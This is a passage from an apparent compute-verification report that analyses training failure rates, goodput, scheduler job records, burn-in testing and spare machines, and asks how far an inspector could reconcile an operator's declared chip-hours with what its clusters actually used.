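The sum for 100,000 chips isn't reliable. The formula assumes that every failure strikes a job that is running normally, but at this size another failure would interrupt more than a quarter of restarts. The result also depends on how λ is defined. The loss is 43 percent of total time if λ counts failures per hour on the clock, and 30 percent if it counts failures per hour of computing. At 16,384 chips the two results differ by less than one percentage point. If failures can also strike during a restart and force it to begin again, the loss at 100,000 chips is about 35 percent.

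Epoch AI calculates that failures would overwhelm a run with Llama's save time only at about 70 million GPUs, where the time between failures equals the save time. If restarts took about five minutes, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama, the time between failures would equal the restart time at only around 600,000 GPUs. Epoch AI proposes keeping spare machines ready to copy the training state from other GPUs' memory, which would shorten the restart time considerably.

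### What engineers can change

Saving in the background reduces c almost to zero. Wan and colleagues tested this on 16,384 GPUs with a 256-billion-parameter model. A conventional save stopped training for 13 seconds, while theirs stopped it for 0.02 seconds, so the job could save after every step. Storage and network bandwidth still limit how often a job can save. A full Beam pretraining checkpoint, for example, took up 7.7 terabytes. Reflection also saved in the background, and it chose the interval by weighing the overhead of saving against the work a failure would destroy, the same trade-off as in the formula.

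Background saving doesn't shorten the restart time, R. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) breaks down an average restart of 6.47 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, assuming that engineers locate the fault instantly. Stopping the job and finding replacement machines takes about two minutes. Loading the checkpoint, reconnecting the GPUs and warming up the software takes the other 4.45 minutes. Counting only those 4.45 minutes, the paper projects losses of 16.5 percent at 64,000 GPUs and 31.8 percent at 128,000. Counting the full 6.47 minutes would raise the second figure to about 46 percent.

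Their own system warms up a standby machine in advance, which reduces the pause to around 20 seconds. That would lower the restart loss at 100,000 chips to about 1 percent. But they measured the 20-second pause on 1,024 GPUs, and restarts tend to take longer on bigger clusters. In Wan and colleagues' tests, requeueing a whole job took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384.

Local repair reduces the number of chips that have to wait. Salpekar and colleagues propose a method for 100,000 GPUs in which the cluster holds many replicas of the model, and when one fails the others continue training. If a failure stopped only one replica in 50, the restart loss in the example would fall from 32 percent to 0.6 percent. They report 80 percent effective training time, so other losses remain. They tested the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs and found no significant harm, although training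 became somewhat less steady.

### How often real runs fail

All these results depend on λ. The chip-hours per interruption, 1/λ, are a run's chips times its hours, divided by its interruptions. For Llama 3 this is about 50,700 chip-hours, which is the source of Epoch AI's round figure of 50,000. Beam's 103 recoveries over 20.2 days give about 28,900.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two shared clusters at Meta and gives a much lower figure. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, or about 8,100 chip-hours. But the paper also gives failure rates for all jobs on more than 128 GPUs, and these imply about 29,500 chip-hours between failures on the larger cluster and 82,000 on the smaller one. At those rates, a 1,024-GPU job would run for 29 or 80 hours between failures. The paper's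 projection of 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs matches the 29,500 figure. An inspector who scaled up from the 7.9 hours would instead get 30 minutes.

The last column below applies each rate to the same imaginary job, with 16,384 chips, 10-second saves and 9.7-minute restarts.

| Source of the rate | Chip-hours per interruption | What counts | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | About 118,000 | All incidents, including manual restarts | 5% |
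| Meta, smaller research cluster | 82,000 | Failures that the scheduler or a health check ties to a machine | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 50,700 | Unexpected interruptions | 9% |
| Meta, larger research cluster | 29,500 | The same as on the smaller cluster | 15% |
| Beam | 28,900 | Recoveries of the training job | 15% |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU research jobs | 8,100 | Failures of jobs of this size | 43% |

The companies don't count the same events. The Llama 3 figure excludes 47 planned interruptions, and including them would lower it to about 45,600. ByteDance includes restarts that engineers chose to make but still has the highest figure. On the research clusters, a failed job counted only if the scheduler attributed the failure to the machine or a serious health warning appeared within 10 minutes before the job ended or 5 minutes after. A crash caused by a bug in the researcher's code normally wouldn't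 count, although it also stops the chips.

Better monitoring can also make a cluster look less reliable. Kokolis and colleagues found that the recorded failure rate tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because the check revealed faults that had probably been there before. An operator that improved its monitoring halfway through an agreement would appear to have more failures.

Epoch AI treats all 419 unexpected Llama 3 interruptions as GPU failures, although over a third had other causes. This doesn't affect the calculation for a cluster of the same size, since the job stops whatever the cause, but it does affect the extrapolation to larger clusters, because the formula scales all interruptions with the number of chips. Epoch AI points out that a software bug doesn't become more frequent just because the cluster has more GPUs.

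### Testing the formula on Llama 3 and Beam

Epoch AI puts the loss at 2.1 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, the model in Meta's 54-day record. It describes this as the time spent on checkpointing and failure recovery, but the figure includes only saving and repeated work. Epoch AI assumes a 4,860-gigabyte checkpoint and storage that could accept 2 terabytes a second, so a save would take 2.43 seconds. It also assumes that the job saved at the best interval, about every four minutes. Elsewhere in the article, it estimates the recovery time at roughly five minutes. Including that time would raise the loss to about 4.9 percent.

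Calculated losses of 2.1 and 4.9 percent are both compatible with Meta's figure, which allows a loss of up to 10 percent, though Meta would probably have said so if it had reached 98 percent effective training time. Less frequent saving could account for much of the difference between the calculated losses and 10 percent. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of an interval used elsewhere. At Llama's failure rate, saving that infrequently would mean losing 8.2 percent to repeated work alone.

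Beam allows a sharper test because Reflection published its exact goodput. With Beam's own interruption rate and median restart time, and the 10-second save from the example, the formula gives a loss of 6.9 percent. The actual loss was about 16.5 percent, more than twice that, even excluding the days when the cluster had other uses. In the final 3.4 days, after the engineers had installed their fixes, the loss was 7.7 percent. That period was short and may have had unusually few interruptions, but the result fits the idea that the formula describes a well-run job better than an average one.

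Kokolis and colleagues report that a similar formula fits the long, high-priority jobs on their clusters fairly well. They couldn't reliably track restart or saving times across all those jobs, so they assumed five minutes for each, and the best saving interval, in both the formula and the job figures they compared it with. The agreement therefore supports their treatment of failure rates and queueing, but it is little evidence of how long real recoveries take.

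### Why real runs lose more

Some failures take much longer to detect than others. A crash usually leaves an error message within about a minute. A job that hangs may log nothing until a timer expires, which takes 30 or 60 minutes with the usual communication software, according to Wan and colleagues. Hangs made up about a tenth of the incidents on ByteDance's platform. If one restart in ten took an extra hour, the average restart time would rise from 9.7 minutes to 15.7, and the restart loss at 16,384 chips would rise from 5.3 percent to 8.6. Faults that corrupt results without an error message can take even longer to detect, and ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one of them.

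Power events, like those that took down Reflection's whole fleet, violate the assumption that chips fail one at a time. A six-hour outage removes 0.8 percent of a month's computing time, whether the cluster has 1,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out power outages, fires and earthquakes.

Software faults depend on what engineers are changing. During one month of large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to the users' own code. Expired login credentials crashed the Beam job because the release it was using didn't include the fix. Neither kind of fault has much to do with the number of chips.

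Failures also cluster. On Meta's research clusters, a few defective machines caused repeated failures until engineers removed them, and one job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times in a loop. A loop like this can use chips for hours without reaching a new checkpoint. Beam's 19 crashes during the slow return to full speed are weaker evidence of clustering. With 103 recoveries and one interruption every 4.7 hours, chance alone would produce between 12 and 20 such crashes, depending on how long each return took.

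Clustering makes the loss harder to predict from month to month. If failures were independent and λ constant, the loss at 16,384 chips would typically vary by only about half a percentage point between months. But on Meta's larger research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. At those rates, the calculated loss for the same imaginary job would range from 7 to 33 percent.

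### What chip count alone can tell an inspector

An inspector can predict almost nothing useful from chip count alone. For 16,384 chips, the published failure rates imply losses of 5 to 43 percent, even assuming the same restart times and saving intervals. Without the highest figure, the range is still 5 to 15 percent. On a cluster of that size, the ten-point difference is about 1.2 million chip-hours a month.

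An inspector who also has the operator's logs can calculate the loss from each interruption and compare the total with the operator's claim. Checkpoint times show how much work each crash could have destroyed, and scheduler records show how long each restart took. For example, if an operator blames 20 interruptions for losing 10 percent of a month, each must have taken an average of 3.6 hours. A loss that large is possible after a power failure, but an operator that usually restarts in ten minutes should be able to show what happened.

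## What the job records of whole clusters show

A report on a finished model leaves out the work its developer abandoned. The best evidence on abandoned work comes from schedulers, the programs that assign chips to jobs. A scheduler logs how many chips each job held, for how long, and how it ended. Several organizations have published studies of every job that ran on a cluster over weeks or months.

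### Meta's research clusters

The largest of these studies, published by Kokolis and colleagues in October 2024, covers 11 months on two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100 GPUs. Together, the clusters ran 4 million jobs and supplied more than 150 million chip-hours. The chips are now old, so the figures are best read as a historical baseline.

On the larger cluster, 60 percent of jobs completed and 24 percent stopped because the program returned an error. The scheduler preempted 10 percent, stopping them to free chips for more urgent work, and put another 2 percent back in the queue. Under 1 percent ran out of time or memory or lost their machine. Users presumably cancelled most of the remaining 3 percent.

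Hardware failures hit only 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs held 18.7 percent of the chip-hours. Most of that time wasn't lost. The scheduler gives each job one final status, however much of its work survived. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 chips for six days, saves a checkpoint every hour, and then loses a machine. It adds 144,000 chip-hours to the total for failed jobs, but the crash destroys only about 500 chip-hours of work on average.

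Kokolis and colleagues estimated the real losses in much the same way. They assumed hourly checkpoints and counted up to half an hour of lost work for each interrupted job. On the larger cluster, 16 percent of the loss from hardware failures came from healthy jobs that the scheduler preempted to restart a bigger job that had crashed. The 1,024-GPU job that restarted 35 times in a loop caused 548 preemptions, which took more than 7,000 GPUs away from other work. At half an hour per GPU, that comes to about 3,500 chip-hours. The logs of the preempted jobs would show no fault, so an inspector would need the scheduler's log to see why they stopped.

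The half hour is an assumption, because Kokolis and colleagues "lack a reliable way for tracking" time spent restarting, saving progress and repeating work at scale. Meta could therefore show which job held which chips, but not how much of each job's time was productive.

The two clusters averaged 83 and 85 percent utilization. If utilization means the share of chips assigned to a job, about 3,900 of the 24,000 chips were without a job on average, which adds up to 2.8 million chip-hours a month. The operator would also have to account for those hours, with evidence that the chips were idle.

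### Cancelled jobs hold most of the time

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) provides an older baseline from 96,260 jobs run over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, Microsoft's internal training service. About 69 percent of the jobs succeeded, but they accounted for less than half of the GPU time. Users killed another 13.5 percent of the jobs, which accounted for nearly 38 percent of the GPU time.

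Large language models seem to have made this more extreme. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters used only to develop language models. About 40 percent of jobs failed, but they used only about 10 percent of the GPU time. Users cancelled about 7 percent of jobs, which used over 60 percent of the GPU time.

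A more recent study found the same on a smaller scale. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs during a single project, in which researchers adapted 70-billion-parameter models to medical text. Cancelled jobs used 73.5 percent of the GPU time and failed jobs used 0.3 percent.

| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Completed | Cancelled | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
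| Philly (Microsoft) | Late 2017 | About 2,500 | 44.5% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | March–August 2023 | 4,704 | 20–30% | Over 60% | About 10% |
| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | 800 | At most 26.2% | 73.5% | 0.3% |

(The percentages are shares of GPU time, not of jobs.)

The failed share falls from row to row, but three clusters with different work and schedulers aren't enough to establish a trend. Even figures for the same cluster can differ between studies. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), which mainly concerns clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime, puts the failed share at 9.3 percent there and at more than a third for Philly. Jeon and colleagues give 17.8 percent for Philly, but their figure for killed jobs would fit "more than a third", so the later study may have classified the jobs differently.

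Cancelled jobs have often done useful work. Konishi and colleagues explain that nobody knows in advance how many steps a model needs, so researchers set a high limit, watch the results, and stop the job when the model has stopped improving. The scheduler then logs a successful training run as cancelled. In the Shanghai study, users also stopped jobs that were poorly configured, paused training to adjust it after a sudden jump in error, and killed jobs that a hardware fault had frozen without an error message. The same status can therefore cover a finished model, an abandoned idea, a run that continued under another job number, or a breakdown.

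Completed jobs aren't always a good use of chips either. Jeon and colleagues had training curves for about 2,500 jobs. On average, successful jobs used 62 percent of their GPU time on the last 0.1 percent of improvement, and killed jobs used 56 percent.

An inspector therefore can't tell from a job's final status whether its compute was wasted, and can't treat a large share of cancelled chip-hours as suspicious. On a cluster where 60 or 70 percent of chip-hours go to cancelled jobs, an operator could run a forbidden training job and stop it by hand without it standing out in the scheduler's statistics.

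### New hardware at Microsoft

*SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes five months on a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 "early-life" accelerators, AI chips so new that engineers don't yet know all the ways they fail. At the start, in March 2025, the cluster averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. The longest run without failure by any large job was 24 hours in March, 37 in April, 26 in May, 56 in June and 80 in July. Each of these figures could come from one lucky job, so they are weak evidence about a typical job. The average recovery time, which is better evidence, fell from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes.

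Use of the cluster changed even more, from 12 percent of all accelerator-hours being non-idle in March to 94.45 percent in July. A baseline that an inspector set in the spring would have been useless by the summer. In the last two months, the chips were not idle for more than 99 percent of the hours that the scheduler had assigned to jobs.

The cluster had about 1.54 million accelerator-hours in July. *SIGMA* reports that users held 3.37 percent of this capacity, or about 52,000 hours, in reserve against failures, but elsewhere gives the unused share as approximately 5 percent, or 77,000 hours. The larger figure probably includes machines that were out of service. The two figures differ by 25,000 hours, more than one percent of the month's total, so an inspector would need a firm definition of a reserve.

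A busy chip may still be doing useless work. In one failed attempt, the team gave part of the model unsuitable starting values, which wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose. If that attempt used 2,048 accelerators, as the final model did, it consumed about 737,000 accelerator-hours, nearly half of what the cluster could supply in a month. The chips were busy throughout, so this time would count as effective use.

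The paper lists two other failures of this kind, which wasted 0.4 and 0.03 days. The worst of the three wasted 500 times as much time as the mildest, mainly because training went on for so long before anyone noticed. An operator with good records could explain all three. But if records of abandoned runs are often lost, the unexplained compute will be small in most months and enormous in a few, and an inspector would struggle to set a baseline.

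### What failed experiments leave behind

People use "failed experiment" for several different events, and these leave different records.

| What happened | Record it normally leaves | What an inspector could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The job crashed | Start and stop times, error log, earlier checkpoints if it got that far | That it ran and stopped; what it computed only if code, data and checkpoints survive |
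| Someone stopped it deliberately | Cancelled status, training curve, checkpoints | The work up to the last checkpoint, but not the reason for stopping |
| It finished and nobody used the result | Completed status, test scores, final model until someone deletes it | As much as for a successful run, while the files exist |
| An engineer debugged interactively | A reservation, perhaps a history of commands | That someone held the chips; very little about why |
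| A reserved machine stood idle | A reservation without a job | That it was idle, if its power draw was low |

Most crashed jobs use little compute. In the Shanghai study, half of the jobs that failed because of a missing file failed within 24 seconds. Hardware and other infrastructure problems caused only 11 percent of the failures, but the jobs they ended accounted for 82 percent of the GPU time used by all failed jobs. These were mostly long pretraining runs, which save checkpoints. The crashed jobs that used the most chip-hours are therefore also the most likely to leave something that can be rerun.

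An operator may be able to account for a crashed job's chip-hours without knowing why it crashed. Jeon and colleagues sorted Philly's failures with more than 230 rules that searched the error logs. The 4.2 percent of failures they could not label had used only 0.2 percent of the GPU time in failed attempts, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. The share was larger at Shanghai, where sixteen "node failures", a label for undiagnosed hardware problems, ended jobs that had run for about 249,000 GPU-hours. That is 14 percent of the GPU time in all the failures the study analyzed, and about 1.2 percent of what the two clusters could have supplied in six months. Checkpoints from before each crash could still account for much of that time.

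Repair records can be very informal. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults in three months on SAKURAONE using messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. The times in the messages were imprecise, so the researchers decided not to calculate repair times. Such messages would help show an inspector that a fault had occurred, but the inspector couldn't use them to settle how many chip-hours were lost.

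Crashes also produce many near-identical jobs. For the eight most common causes of failure on Philly, each affected user met the same problem 39 times on average, and one engineer submitted a series of jobs that ran out of memory. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors require near-duplicates to be rare. On this evidence, that rule would have flagged a lot of ordinary debugging. Inspectors might do better to check whether the repeated jobs were short, since an operator gains little by hiding work in jobs that fail within a minute.

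When someone deliberately stops a job, its checkpoints may show what it was doing but not why it was stopped. Inspectors don't need to know why for reconciliation. But a run's purpose matters under an agreement that restricts certain kinds of research, because one run may test a permitted idea while another with nearly the same code tests a forbidden one. The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs into types by the group that submitted them and by metadata such as the job's name, and some jobs remained unclassified. That was good enough for their study, but an operator can give a job any name, including a misleading one.

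Failure statistics don't count runs that finish but go unused, because the scheduler logs them as completed. If a researcher compares ten finished models and keeps one, the log records all ten runs as completed. These runs are easy to verify at first because each has a final model and usually test scores. But storing large models costs money, so without a retention rule, an honest operator would probably delete the nine unused models long before an inspector asked for them.

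Interactive debugging is the hardest to document. An engineer reserves some chips, types commands, changes the code and tries again, so there may be no fixed program for an inspector to rerun. Small jobs, which presumably include most of this work, used their chips lightly on SAKURAONE. Typical GPU utilization was about 23 percent for jobs on one server (eight GPUs) and 18 percent for jobs on two, compared with 98 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 servers. Single-server jobs accounted for only 1.8 percent of the GPU time, which helps an inspector. But in the Shanghai data, requests for debugging jobs ranged widely in size, since engineers sometimes have to test code at the scale at which it will run.

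GPUs can also sit idle during a running job. The Shanghai researchers profiled one test of a model's programming ability. Loading the model and preparing data took 29.5 percent of the time. Checking the programs the model had written took another 19 percent, and the GPU did nothing during that check. The scheduler would have listed the GPU as occupied throughout. The operator can explain such pauses if the same test always produces them, and an inspector could check this by running the test once.

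### Experiments, final runs and the counting rule

None of these studies gives the split of compute between experiments and final runs, and their categories can't be converted into that split. At Shanghai, pretraining took 94 percent of the GPU time on one cluster and 69.5 percent on the other, but those figures include failed attempts and abandoned configurations as well as the runs that produced released models. The 20 to 30 percent in completed jobs isn't the share for final runs either, because a run that engineers restart several times appears in the log as a series of failed and cancelled jobs.

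Job size doesn't separate the two any better. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 or more servers accounted for 73 percent of the GPU time, and in the project's main phase researchers used jobs of 17 to 32 servers to try out various datasets and starting models. *SIGMA* provides a rare figure for time lost to an abandoned attempt. The attempt with bad starting values wasted a fifth as many days as the final model's 75-day run took, and there may have been other abandoned attempts.

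The share of compute that goes to experiments matters because experiments tend to have worse records. Suppose a data center has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and its operator can document everything except 5 percent of its experimental work. If experiments take half of the total, the residual is 180,000 chip-hours, or 2.5 percent. If they take 80 percent, it is 288,000, or 4 percent. A change in the research program could therefore move the residual by more than one percent of the total even if record-keeping stayed the same.

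Regulators have a related dispute about whether a model's declared compute should include failed runs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count everything that goes into a project, including discarded runs. They point out that developers often train several models and keep the best, so the rejected models contribute to the result. They also fear that developers would move work into any category the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from.

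The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, takes the other side. According to Casper and colleagues, its 2024 guidelines recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and recomputation. Erben and colleagues give similar advice on discarded branches for the EU AI Act. The case for this rule is that a crashed experiment doesn't make the finished model more capable, and that a developer who experiments carefully shouldn't cross a regulatory threshold sooner than one who doesn't.

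Whether a discarded run counts toward a threshold on a single model should probably depend on why it was discarded. Repeating 200 steps after a crash adds nothing to the model, but training ten models and choosing the best does add something, so excluding the other nine would understate the compute used to get the result. It's often hard to say which model an experiment belongs to, though, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research will leave gray areas.

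An inspector comparing records with meters can avoid that question, since the operator has to declare every run, whichever model it served. Even the broad rule from Casper and colleagues would leave gaps, because it exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and accepts reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical. Those concessions make sense in a rule about thresholds, but a reconciliation has to account for the chips that exempt work uses, and it needs records rather than estimates. Their most useful proposal for an inspector is an itemized report in which the developer lists and justifies each estimate and exemption. If each item also included chip-hours and job numbers, an inspector could compare it with the scheduler's log.

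### Research by AI agents

Jobs use chips unevenly, which helps inspectors. On Meta's research clusters, more than 90 percent of jobs used less than one full server, and these jobs used less than 10 percent of the GPU time in total. On the larger cluster, jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66 percent. An inspector could verify most of the chip-hours by checking a small number of large jobs. But the 10 percent or so used by small jobs is still far more than the one percent that could matter at a large site, and it is spread over millions of jobs that nobody has much reason to document.

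Research by agents will probably add to those small jobs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. No published figures seem to show how many of their jobs fail, how many chip-hours those jobs use, or how many go unrecorded.

One smaller system suggests what such records could look like. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that propose changes to a training program and test them on a GPU cluster. The system counts trials that improved the result, trials that didn't, and trials that failed, and it separates jobs that crashed while running from jobs that failed a check before using any GPU time. These records are tidier than what most human researchers leave behind, and software can produce them with almost no effort.

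But the system's compute figures are estimates, not measurements. For one task, the paper gives an upper bound of 4,000 chip-hours for 1,500 trials, assuming that every trial used eight GPUs and ran until its 20-minute time limit. If the trials ran for only half that time on average, they used 2,000 chip-hours, and an operator that declared the upper bound could hide another 2,000. The figures also cover only the search, and include most but not all of the compute used by failed runs. The list of statuses includes "scheduler bookkeeping loss", so records can go missing in an automated system too.

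The number of jobs could become a problem before the number of chip-hours does. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, counted over 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster. If 30,000 agents each started one 20-minute job on eight chips every day, they would submit about 900,000 jobs a month, roughly two and a half times the average on Meta's two clusters combined. Those jobs would use 2.4 million chip-hours. If records were missing for 2 percent of the jobs, 48,000 chip-hours would be unexplained, or 0.7 percent of the monthly total at a data center with 10,000 chips.

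Agents could also make the records better. A human researcher rarely writes down why an experiment seemed worth trying, but an agent's transcript may include its plan, the code it wrote and its interpretation of the result. The operator would still need to link each job number to the agent that submitted the job. Otherwise, it might be unable to show which agent used which chips, even with complete transcripts and a complete scheduler log.

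## What operators report about testing, maintenance and spare machines

A scheduler logs only the machines that are available for jobs. Before a new machine joins that pool, and whenever engineers take it out for repairs or updates, its chips may run at full power on work that no job record covers. Operators record that work in testing tools, repair tickets and maintenance systems. If an operator hands over only the scheduler's log, all of that work ends up in the residual.

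### Acceptance tests on new machines

An acceptance test, or burn-in, stresses a new machine to expose faults before it runs real workloads. Reflection tests every new machine for 2 to 2.5 hours, loading the GPUs, the CPU and the connections between them. Before accepting a GB300 cluster, it also tests whole racks.

*Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026), from the cloud provider Crusoe, gives more detail about such tests, though it is a vendor's description of its own product. It describes up to 30 tests per machine, from checks that every part is present to long periods of heavy load. One test confirms that each GPU can sustain its rated power. Another raises and lowers the load 20 times, because some power faults appear only when demand changes. Crusoe also runs training jobs across several machines before handing over a cluster. The company does not say how long any of this takes.

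Testing a whole cluster takes longer than testing one machine. RDP, which sells GPU hardware, advises buyers to start with a basic test of 2 to 4 hours and finish with a real training job of 12 to 48 hours on the full cluster. Under its burn-in guide, the burn-in ends only after 48 hours without an uncorrectable error or a dropped network link, so it takes longer if faults keep appearing. These are a seller's recommendations rather than records of what a large operator did.

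*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is a first-hand report on a family of open language models. Both of the clusters that trained the models needed a burn-in period, during which engineers found badly seated cables and a communication library that listed the machines in the wrong order. They needed the hardware vendors' help to fix these problems. An operator can't predict exactly how long a burn-in will last because it doesn't know how many such faults it will find.

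Standard burn-in tests also miss machines that work but run slowly. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon finds these machines on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. With only burn-in and standard communication tests, training averaged 6.6 hours between failures and an MFU of 5 percent. After the team added continuous monitoring and longer performance tests, the averages rose to 16.7 hours and 17 percent. Other changes may have contributed, since the team also found that better CPU settings could raise training speed by up to 15 percent.

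Results like these give honest operators a reason to test for longer, with loads that resemble training. Amazon's performance tests imitate the communication in a training job, and Crusoe runs actual training jobs. An inspector therefore can't treat a training-like load during burn-in as evidence of cheating. (What a meter can distinguish is a separate question.)

AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes a procedure in which the testing software labels each machine with its results, using separate labels for the GPUs, the network cards and the cluster test. A label shows that a machine passed but not necessarily how long its chips ran, so an inspector would also want start and stop times.

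### Retests and the wait for repair

At Reflection, a repaired machine has to pass the same 2 to 2.5 hour test as a new one. Amazon's retest takes one to two hours. Liu and colleagues run it after a repair or when monitoring flags a machine as slow, rather than on a regular schedule. Part of the retest checks communication between two machines, so it also occupies a second one.

Many of these tests don't follow a crash. Amazon's monitoring compares each machine with the others in the same job, and in an evaluation it wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples. Even at an honest data center, an inspector would find some retests that don't match a failed job.

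Operators also keep histories of machines that fail repeatedly. Reflection uses a two-strike policy for each health check to identify these machines, and Amazon's engineers replace a machine that returns for repair three times in a week. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 faulty servers partly by counting each server's repair tickets and the times it had left the scheduler. An inspector could use the same histories to check whether a machine was really out of service.

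Repairs take much longer than retests. *SIGMA* reports that repairs on Microsoft's early-life cluster often took several days. In March 2025, 13.7 percent of the cluster's accelerator-hours (about 192,000) were unavailable. By July the share had fallen to 2.2 percent (about 34,000).

Two other steps became much faster between March and August. The average time to detect a fault fell from 26.8 hours to 0.6, and the time to validate a machine before it returned to service fell from 28.8 hours to 4.5. The total fell from 55.5 hours to 5.0, not counting any wait for replacement hardware. The paper's overview gives a drop from 116 hours to 12, possibly because it includes that wait.

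A machine with a broken network card is useless for a large training job, but its GPUs may still work, so a repair ticket doesn't prove that the chips were idle.

The relevant records may also belong to two organizations. When *SIGMA*'s platform detects a hardware fault, it automatically opens a ticket with Microsoft's Azure cloud team, which withdraws the faulty machine and moves its virtual machine (the software environment that users see) to a healthy one. The platform's records then continue under the same name on different hardware, while the broken machine stays with the cloud team. Hoffman and Smith (2026) managed GPU fleets for two years, and in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* they list "invisible" states of the underlying hardware among the main difficulties. An inspector would do better to track physical chips by serial number than by machine name, and to get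 repair records from the cloud provider if the developer rents its machines.

### Health checks and profiling

Routine health checks are frequent but use little compute. On Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues ran them every five minutes, looking for GPU error codes, missing file systems and failed services. The checks mostly read status information, which needs hardly any arithmetic from the GPUs. Even if each check had occupied a GPU for a full second, the checks would have taken only 0.3 percent of its time. Machines that failed a check were removed from the scheduler, some immediately and others after their current job, and stayed out until engineers had fixed them.

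Other checks run just before a job starts. On the OLMo clusters, the scheduler ran a matrix multiplication on the assigned GPUs and withdrew the machine if it failed. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) proposes quick tests for problems such as an overheated GPU or too little free memory, but only for large jobs, because the overhead would be too great for small ones. Overhead is also a concern for research by agents. If each of 900,000 small jobs a month began with a ten-second check on eight chips, the checks would use 20,000 chip-hours. At a data center with 10,000 chips, that is 0.3 percent of the monthly total.

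Profiling means measuring where a program spends its time. Reflection left its tracing software on throughout the Beam run and reports negligible overhead. Collecting statistics about the model added more overhead. On about 6,000 GPUs, it initially took 15 seconds per step, or about 26 chip-hours each time. Reflection's engineers reduced this to about one second and collected the statistics every ten steps, so the average overhead was about a tenth of a second per step.

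The job record already covers those seconds, though they lower the job's MFU. Engineers also run separate profiling jobs, which would normally appear in the scheduler's log as short experiments. Published figures for their chip time are hard to find.

### Small trials before a launch

Before a large run, engineers test the software on fewer chips. Reflection compared the trial's training error, step time and memory use with the values it expected. It also prepared one software image for the whole run, including relaunches and debugging sessions. An inspector could use that image to rerun a trial and to see what code a debugging session started from, but not what the engineer typed afterwards.

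*SIGMA* reports that Microsoft's engineers used 16 accelerators to narrow down the ways of dividing the model among chips, then tested the remaining options at full scale. The small trials would have used only 0.8 percent of the cluster's capacity even if they had run throughout July 2025. But one hour on 2,048 accelerators uses as much chip time as more than five days on 16, so a few brief full-scale tests could have used more chip time than all the small trials.

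The scheduler should record most of this work, because trials need the same software and machines as ordinary jobs. Trials belong with the other experiments in an operator's accounts, and the operator mainly needs to link each one to the run it prepared for.

### Firmware and driver updates

Some updates interrupt a training job, as with the planned interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Others happen between jobs. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", in which engineers shut down small amounts of capacity in a repeating cycle. According to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, they empty one group of machines of work, install the waiting updates, test the machines and return them before moving to the next group, while all the other groups stay in service. Meta said in a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, that detailed health checks let it roll out critical upgrades continuously.

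The chips do little while a machine installs software and restarts, but the tests afterwards can load them heavily. Akesson and Volta at Crusoe repeat only the acceptance tests related to what changed. The maintenance system would normally record the times and software versions, while the scheduler may show only that the machine was unavailable.

Updates can also change how often jobs fail. Kokolis and colleagues found that a driver bug was the main cause of job failures on the larger of Meta's research clusters in late 2023, until engineers fixed it. An inspector who knew the dates of driver updates could check whether a change in the residual coincided with one of them.

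### Spare machines

Spare machines use far more chip-hours than testing does. They have power and can do useful work, but the main run's records don't include them. For Beam, Reflection gave the main job 16 of the 18 machines in each rack. The other two, 11 percent of the rack, did lower-priority work while they were available to replace a failed machine.

Each rack holds 72 GPUs, of which the main job used 64. If the pretraining run's 6,144 GPUs followed this layout, they occupied 96 racks, which contained another 768 GPUs. Over 21.9 days, those spares supplied about 404,000 chip-hours, none of which were included in the 3.23 million chip-hours used to calculate Beam's goodput. At the main run's average speed, the spares would have provided about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of Beam's pretraining compute.

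The spares would have been poor hardware for a hidden copy of the main run. Reflection chose the 16 best-performing machines in each rack, which left the slowest two as spares, and each pair could reach the others only over the slower network between racks. Jobs on the spares also had to free up a machine whenever the main job needed a replacement. These conditions would have suited small experiments and agents much better than a large training run.

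An operator can account for warm spares if it logs their jobs as carefully as the main job, although a spare's job may leave no finished result if it is interrupted to free up the machine.

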